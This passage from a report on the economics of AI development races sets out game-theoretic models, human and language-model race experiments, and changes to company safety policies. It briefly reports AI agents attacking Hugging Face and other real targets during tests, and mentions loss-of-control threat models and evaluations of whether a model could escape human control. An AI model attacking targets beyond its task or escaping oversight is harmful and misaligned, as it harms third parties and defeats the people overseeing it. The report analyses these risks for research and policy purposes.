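| Both release at once | 0.445 | 0.445 |

When the first mover keeps 70 percent, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, and both release immediately. This creates a 19 percent chance that at least one of them releases an unsafe product, which testing would have prevented. When the first mover keeps 60 percent, the firms face an assurance game, and each releases immediately only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

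Competition can instead delay a release that the firms would have made if they had decided jointly. This can happen if tests are unreliable and the two products are so similar that they probably share the same faults. Each firm can then learn more from its rival's release than from its own tests, so each has a reason to let the other go first. But similarity does not always make firms cautious, because it also makes it more likely that both products are safe, which raises the value of having released first.

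Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other to release first. At still higher risk, neither would release early even if they cooperated. This suggests that competition could be less dangerous for technologies that everyone considers very risky. But the model allows a firm to withdraw an unsafe product after one bad period. A company could withdraw a faulty chatbot, but nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped control, so waiting for a rival to release one first would not protect anyone.

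### Customers who pay for safety

Brundage's suggestion that customers might reward careful companies also has a formal counterpart in Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where several competing firms build services on one provider's language model. For example, travel agencies might use it to answer customers' questions and lose business when it gives bad legal advice. Both the firms and the provider can pay for more safety training.

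Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The provider may invest too little, because it has to share the benefits with the agencies when they negotiate its fees. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

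Tsoy limits the model to small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophic ones. Firms can learn from frequent accidents and save money by preventing them, so competition rewards careful firms. A company that neglects a rare catastrophic risk may have lower costs than its rivals for years. Competition could therefore make chatbots more polite and reliable while making loss of control more likely.

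### The assumptions behind the common result

The models in which competition increases catastrophic risk all assume that precautions slow developers down. But a team might take a precaution to win the race if it also makes the system more useful. For example, an AI agent that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell. The models apply better to precautions that only delay a release, such as long tests for dangers that customers would never see.

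For competition to reduce safety, competitors also have to believe that speed affects their chances of winning something valuable. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states take full precautions as the decisiveness of the race falls towards zero. Even a strong belief in a decisive advantage is less dangerous when enmity is low. In the 2013 model, teams that do not mind who succeeds have no reason to cut corners.

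In Gan's model, slowing down makes sense only if labs learn more about safety over time. Otherwise, each extra month would only prolong their exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. People who doubt that researchers can use extra time well therefore have a reason to reject a slowdown, even if they accept the rest of the model.

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the value of a month for real AI developers, so the models are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the chance of a disaster. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the inputs, as it does for information and larger budgets.

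Finally, the competitors in these models calculate their interests correctly and cannot make binding agreements. They give up safety even though a disaster would hurt them all, because each weighs that risk against the chance of winning. Whether the prospect of a bad enough disaster would stop them depends on how a model treats the option of not building at all.

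## Whether fear of catastrophe stops a race

During the Cold War, the expected destruction from a nuclear war gave both superpowers a strong reason not to start one. Fear of an AI catastrophe might restrain rivals in the same way, but economists who have modelled this disagree. In some models, making the catastrophe worse does not change the decision to go ahead, while in others it makes a joint slowdown possible. The answer depends mainly on what a rival does when one side holds back.

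### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader *I*, and a safe AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. With probability *q*, the AGI is misaligned and causes a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are:

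- for the leader, (1 − *q*)(1 − *S*)*V* − *qD* − *I*
- for the follower, (1 − *q*)*SV* − *qD*

If a country expects its rival to deploy when it holds back, it will compare these two payoffs. Both include the expected damage, *qD*, so it cancels out. If *S* is below one half, leading is better whenever *V* is above *I* / ((1 − *q*)(1 − 2*S*)), however large *D* is.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to be above (*I* + *qD*) / ((1 − *q*)(1 − *S*)). This second threshold rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a rational country deploys even though its expected payoff is negative. The table uses invented numbers, with *I* at 10, *q* at 20 percent, and *S* at 0 because the winner takes everything.

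| Cost of a catastrophe to each side (*D*) | Leading beats following if *V* is above | Deployment is worthwhile in itself if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

If *V* is 30 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each side wants to lead. Both would lose nothing if neither deployed, but a country that is sure its rival will deploy cannot choose that outcome.

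Fear of catastrophe deters a nuclear first strike because a country that holds back can expect peace. Holding back in an AI race, however, does not protect a country from a rival's misaligned AGI. An article from the Lowy Institute therefore describes mutually assured destruction in the AI race as "merely a baseline condition".

A country has more reason to race if it thinks its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent for its own system and 30 percent for its rival's. When *D* is 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected damage, which equals the whole cost of deployment. The country would then be willing to deploy first for any prize, however small. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with *D*. One of Tan's examples is Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors. If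 both sides think their own system is safer, a greater danger speeds up the race.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow anyone down. It would raise everyone's estimate of the damage without changing the advantage of being first.

Tan assumes that the chance of catastrophe falls as safety research continues. But Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, so the comparison leaves out the benefit both sides would get from deploying later.

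### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses will probably fail unless something changes the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is a liability that does not cancel out because it falls only on the leader. Before deploying, a developer would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without independent safety certification. The forfeiture has to come before any catastrophe, since there might be nobody left to collect the money afterwards.

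In a winner-takes-all race, the liability has to be 2*D* to make the leader count the damage to both sides. When *D* is 100, this raises the threshold for leading from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two sides combined. Under Tan's formula, a developer pays the liability only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. A developer that deployed without certification would forfeit its deposit either way, so a deposit of 40 would deter it as much as a 20 percent chance of paying 200.

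Nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan acknowledges, but a smaller one would still help, especially against lesser disasters. A deposit would also require an authority that could collect it from whoever leads the race, and no authority has that power over both the United States and China.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pass on part of its gains. The follower's share must be at least *qD* / (*I* + 2*qD*) to raise the threshold to the same safe level. In the example, that share is 40 percent when *D* is 100 and about 49 percent when *D* is 1,000. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first. However, a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay.

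Tan expects verification to help early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival cannot yet deploy has no need to hurry. Near the end of the race, verification could have the opposite effect, because a country that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system unless it expected a share of the winner's prize.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries choosing between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a country that stays at the baseline while its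 rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16.

| Shared cost (*c*) | Rival's choice | Payoff from the baseline | Payoff from accelerating |
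|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 46 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 14 | 30 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 16 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30, because the cost cancels out, as Tan also found. If the rival stays at the baseline, a higher cost makes restraint the better choice. A greater danger can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but it never gives a country a reason to hold back while its rival accelerates.

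This partly depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If it did add danger, a country could make itself safer by holding back even while its rival accelerated.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. They find that cooperation is easier if careful development brings higher returns before AGI arrives and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Believing that AGI is imminent weakens cooperation that depends on these returns.

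*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model. Winning safely is worth *W*, losing to a rival's safe system is worth −*W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D* to everyone. If both countries build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
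| **Build** | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If the rival builds, building is better by (1 − *q*)*W*, because the damage again cancels out. If the rival holds back, building is better only if (1 − *q*)*W* is larger than *qD*, so the race becomes an assurance game once *q* is above *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

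The essay is a reply to people such as Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". One reader objected that winning could be as good as doom is bad, for instance to a leader who hoped a superintelligence would greatly extend human life. The threshold for deterrence would then be about 50 percent after all.

In an assurance game, a country holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The more likely a catastrophe is, the less confidence it needs. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent, just above the threshold, a country must be at least 90 percent sure that its rival will hold back. The required confidence falls to 44 percent if the probability is 20 percent, and to 11 percent if it is 50 percent.

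Fear of defeat makes a race harder to stop. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, if losing to a rival's safe system is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence a side needs that its rival will hold back before doing so itself rises from 44 to 71 percent. The race is still an assurance game, as Katzke and Futerman also argue.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between two states that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. As the harm from a catastrophe rises, the states can move from certain racing to an assurance game, where each will pause only if it expects the other to, and then to a situation in which both pause without needing to trust each other. This last outcome is possible because a state that takes full precautions can still win, so its caution reduces the danger even if its rival races. A state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to catch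 up.

Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, and that once a race is under way, a country should assume its rival will accelerate. This argument would be conclusive if rivals could not respond to each other during the race.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other at any time. Each chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. When either firm is above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the leading firm moves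 further above the threshold.

Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at a rate of α − β. Suppose that the firms are tied at the safety threshold, each earns 1 a year, and they discount future profits at a rate *r*, which is higher than α − β:

1. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no hazard. The present value of each firm's profits is 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).
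2. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a constant hazard *h* could end them at any time. This has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so the present value is 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*).
3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means that *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 per year, the firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year. At that hazard, with a discount rate of 15 percent, both choices are worth 10. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, pacing is still worth 10 but racing is worth only 6.7. If the hazard grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing one.

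A second cutoff determines whether racing can also sustain itself. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, because its rival does not slow down in return. The percentages in the table assume that α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not |
| From there to (1 − *g*)α, here 15% a year | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
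| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not |

These results assume that firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. If they can also respond to past behaviour, they can sustain pacing in the middle range by threatening to race forever if either firm stops pacing. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 2 and 6 percent a year.

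Firms that care only about their profits can keep racing despite a large risk of disaster. In this example, a constant hazard of 4 percent a year is too low to make them slow down, yet it adds up to a 33 percent chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

Fear of catastrophe can also come too late to stop a race. If capabilities are already above the threshold, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 10 percent a year and the other numbers unchanged, tied firms would pause for up to about 3.2 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, for example because safety research was already a decade behind, they would be better off racing.

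### Hidden progress and distrust

AI companies can use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, so a firm can race in secret during the lag and build an advantage its rival cannot undo.

Pacing fails however short the lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest workable lag is about one year at a hazard of 6 percent a year and nearly six years at 10 percent. But with any lag at all, joint racing remains an equilibrium even when the hazard is very high. Evaluators inside companies could shorten the lag by revealing progress earlier.

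An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart but keeps earning money from the technology it already has. The danger ends when both firms have stopped. If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does too. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will be developing alone and will want to stop too.

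Slow detection can keep fear of catastrophe from stopping a race. If a firm cannot count on its rival to notice in time, both may keep going until disaster is certain. Two rational firms will also race to disaster if each suspects strongly enough that the other is irrational and will never stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

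Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit an assurance game, though they are weak evidence because neither man gave up anything by supporting a hypothetical pause.

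### Why the models disagree

Tan's race ends with one irreversible deployment, after which the follower can do nothing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, so one can slow down and see whether the other follows. The disagreement depends more on whether one side's restraint can change the other's behaviour before the disaster than on irreversibility, since stopping is also irreversible in *Racing to Ruin*.

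The models also assign different values to second place. In Tan's main case, the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI and has little to protect by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning until a disaster, so each has an income to lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race is much less frightening if AI does not bring a decisive strategic advantage.

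Finally, Fudenberg and Koh, like Abraham and colleagues, assume that both sides agree about the danger. Tan's saviour premium appears when each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Two governments could therefore believe that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and still race, each to keep the other from building it unsafely.

The adjustable-speed model describes AI development so far better, because companies release a series of models and several of them earn money at once. Tan's model would fit better if one more step could bring lasting dominance. Fear of catastrophe might then slow the race for years but no longer do so just before the end, when a laggard would have the most to lose by waiting.

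Some observations could help to tell the models apart.

| Observation | If Tan's model fits | If Fudenberg and Koh's model fits |
|---|---|---|
| One developer visibly slows down | Rivals keep going | Rivals also slow down if the danger is high enough |
| A serious accident raises estimates of the danger | No lasting delay without liability or prize-sharing | Joint delays become more likely |
| One developer makes a major breakthrough | The others lose nearly everything | The others keep earning |
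| Developers reveal internal progress sooner | Calm at first, then a sprint near the end | Pacing becomes easier to sustain |

Continued racing would not confirm Tan's model, because Fudenberg and Koh also expect racing when the hazard is low and say it can happen at intermediate levels if each firm expects the other to race. A long joint slowdown between close rivals, without new liability or a shared prize, would be stronger evidence, and it would count against Tan's model. The strongest evidence against Fudenberg and Koh's model would be rivals that kept racing even though they agreed the danger was very high, could see each other's progress, and were still close enough to the safety threshold for a pause to help.

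## What experiments and company conduct show

The formal models predict that competitors will give up safety when speed could change who wins. Researchers can test this by having people race for real money or by looking at what AI companies have done under pressure from rivals.

### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race was expected to last nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and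 tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose each, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end of the race, however, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, six Unsafe choices in nine rounds meant a 40 percent risk.

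The table shows a player's expected payoff in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice every time.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, choosing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the table describes an assurance game. But real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, and one Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race, that single choice carried a risk of only 10 percent, even in the group with the highest maximum risk.

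Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and players' choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group.

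The researchers added the 10 percent risk group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. People seem to have responded somewhat to a large difference in danger. However, the groups differed in more than risk, since 69 percent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent risk group.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. But some pairs played more riskily than others throughout. In an analysis that adjusts for this, the 65 percent falls to about 57, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard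 of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe only when both sides had just chosen Safe. Even that result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

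The experiment is tentative evidence that one competitor's risk-taking encourages the other's once a race is under way. It cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant faced the same competition, and nobody developed the technology alone or raced for a smaller prize. Since Unsafe paid more in every round, even a player who did not care about winning had a reason to choose it. A setback cost only the player who took the risk, and at most a few pounds, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

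### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game against copies of themselves, in 30 two-player races each. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

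Individual models behaved much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues grouped races with similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded to danger far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. The best predictor of the next move was the opponent's last move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but position in the race for GPT-5-nano.

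A single sentence of instructions could affect the models' choices more than all of this. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured by the gambling task, made almost no difference to how they raced.

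Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither set of results shows the steady rise in danger that Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when more teams join a race. But adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, so this is not a clean test of the prediction.

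It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Its play could also change when the researchers kept the rules the same but changed the story around them. A model that plays this way may be reacting to words such as "safe" rather than weighing risks.

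These results are therefore poor evidence about how AI company leaders behave. They are more relevant to a company that lets AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, because its caution could depend heavily on which model it uses and the wording of the instructions it gives them.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The best evidence from companies would be a case where one planned a precaution, then dropped it after seeing a rival advance. Outsiders rarely see such decisions. Most public evidence consists of changes to written policies and of reports that do not establish why a company acted as it did.

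In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Arms race models would predict this of a company whose rivals were catching up. OpenAI gave a technical reason for changing how it tests. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve its models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace, alongside slower expert reviews. Automated tests can be quicker without being worse, so a shorter review is not necessarily less careful.

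The same update made OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. But if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

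Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this clause. The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's carelessness to put pressure on its own standards, but it only permits OpenAI to lower them. If OpenAI used the clause, that would be evidence of an actual reduction in safety, and the company has promised to disclose any such use.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a set of measures it would take whatever other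 companies did, and a more ambitious set that it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, not all of them about competition. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also complained of a political climate hostile to regulation. Finally, some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said it would probably require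 help from national security agencies.

Anthropic put more weight on competition elsewhere. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is close to the reasoning in the formal models, but Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would put it at a disadvantage to competitors, not because it had already fallen behind by keeping it.

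The new policy still contains promises to delay development, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
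| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the table's second row, Anthropic behaves like a player in an assurance game who will hold back if the others do. Anthropic makes no firm promise in its policy for a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the formal models. It says it would strongly consider a pause in that case too, but this leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

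A company can also use competition as an excuse, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting it wants to sell more. Anthropic had some reason not to invent this explanation, because it has built its reputation on safety and the change drew criticism. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that doing so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

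A court may eventually learn more about how OpenAI makes such decisions. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state still has to prove these allegations. Even if it does, that would not necessarily show that OpenAI was reacting to a particular rival, since a company can also hurry for the sake of growth.

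### Companies that slowed down anyway

Companies have also accepted delays and weaker products for the sake of safety while competing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

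Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. New monitoring systems used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models they monitored. OpenAI said the security work had caused great cost and delays to its research. In September, it scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026).

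OpenAI did not make its August slowdown conditional on its rivals doing the same, so it could still stop despite competition. But it acted after its agents had attacked another company, when another failure could have brought more lawsuits and regulation. The slowdown is therefore weaker evidence that a company would slow down before its first serious accident. It was also short, lasting two weeks, compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks safety work could use.

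Moonshot decided in October 2026, without a comparable accident beforehand, to remove material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model harder to misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

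This was a real sacrifice in a race where buyers and governments compare test scores, and Moonshot made it on a model whose weights it was about to publish. But it was small enough that Kimi K3.1 Pro still became the best open-weight model. Moonshot may have lost little business, since most customers do not buy a model for its ability to attack computer networks. The change reduces the risk of human misuse rather than the risk that the developer loses control of the model.

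Other Chinese developers have begun to take safety more seriously, as Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes in a column for Bloomberg. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent, or about 31. Several of the largest Chinese companies have recently gone further:

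- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including the first independent tests of extreme risks that a major Chinese AI company had released.
- DeepSeek hired outside experts to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

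Chinese companies may now be competing partly on safety, as Brundage suggested companies might if customers rewarded it, but government pressure also gives them a reason to act. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government safety framework published in September explicitly covers loss of control. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party has little interest in letting machines go uncontrolled if that threatens its own power. Alibaba may also have kept its best model closed to make more money from it. Even if rivalry is the cause, most of these steps are visible to customers and regulators, whereas the formal models predict that companies will cut the precautions nobody sees.

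### How well the record fits the models

The evidence supports the basic assumption of the economists' models that a company's safety decisions depend on its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this into their policies, and Anthropic explained its change with an argument much like the economists'. There is much less evidence that competition has made a particular AI system more dangerous. The strongest evidence is the reports of shorter testing, but they do not show that a rival's progress was the reason.

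The slowdowns at OpenAI and the sacrifice at Moonshot rule out only the version of the theory in which competitors abandon every precaution. Most of the models predict that companies will take fewer precautions than they would without rivals. Whether OpenAI's two-week pause fits that prediction depends on whether it would have paused for longer without rivals, which nobody outside the company can tell.

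Developers could settle more of this by reporting what share of their computing power goes to safety research, testing and monitoring, using common definitions so that work on product reliability does not count as protection against catastrophe. OpenAI's 20 percent figure does not show this share, because it compares the computing power used for monitoring only with the power used to run the monitored models. If safety's share fell whenever the gap between companies narrowed and recovered when the gap widened, that would support the race models. The total amount matters too, since a company whose computing power is growing fast can devote a smaller share of it to safety and still do more safety work every year.

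For each release, companies could also record how long testers had with the final version, which tests they had planned and which they skipped. The timing of changes would be especially useful. Suppose a company schedules 30 days of testing for a model but cuts this to ten just after a rival's surprise release, while another of its models, with no close competitor, keeps its full 30 days. That would be strong evidence that the rival's release caused the cut, especially if automation had not replaced the dropped tests. The outside auditors required by the White House Accord could collect these records without publishing trade secrets.

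Experimenters could fill the other gap by randomly assigning people to develop a technology alone, race for a small prize, or race for a large one. In the races, a setback would hurt both players. If people took the same risks in every group, the pressure to win would be a poor explanation for unsafe choices. If they took more risks as the prize grew, the experiment would support the mechanism that Fernández Domingos and Han could not test.

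## Whether a lead buys the time to secure control

A company that is well ahead of its rivals can stop to test or repair a model without falling behind. Advocates of a wide American lead therefore see it as a way to gain time for safety work. People who put control first doubt that a lead would last long enough, or that the leader would use it for that work. The dispute depends on how much control developers have now, whether extra time would give them more, and whether the leader would accept the delay.

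### How secure control is now

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests.

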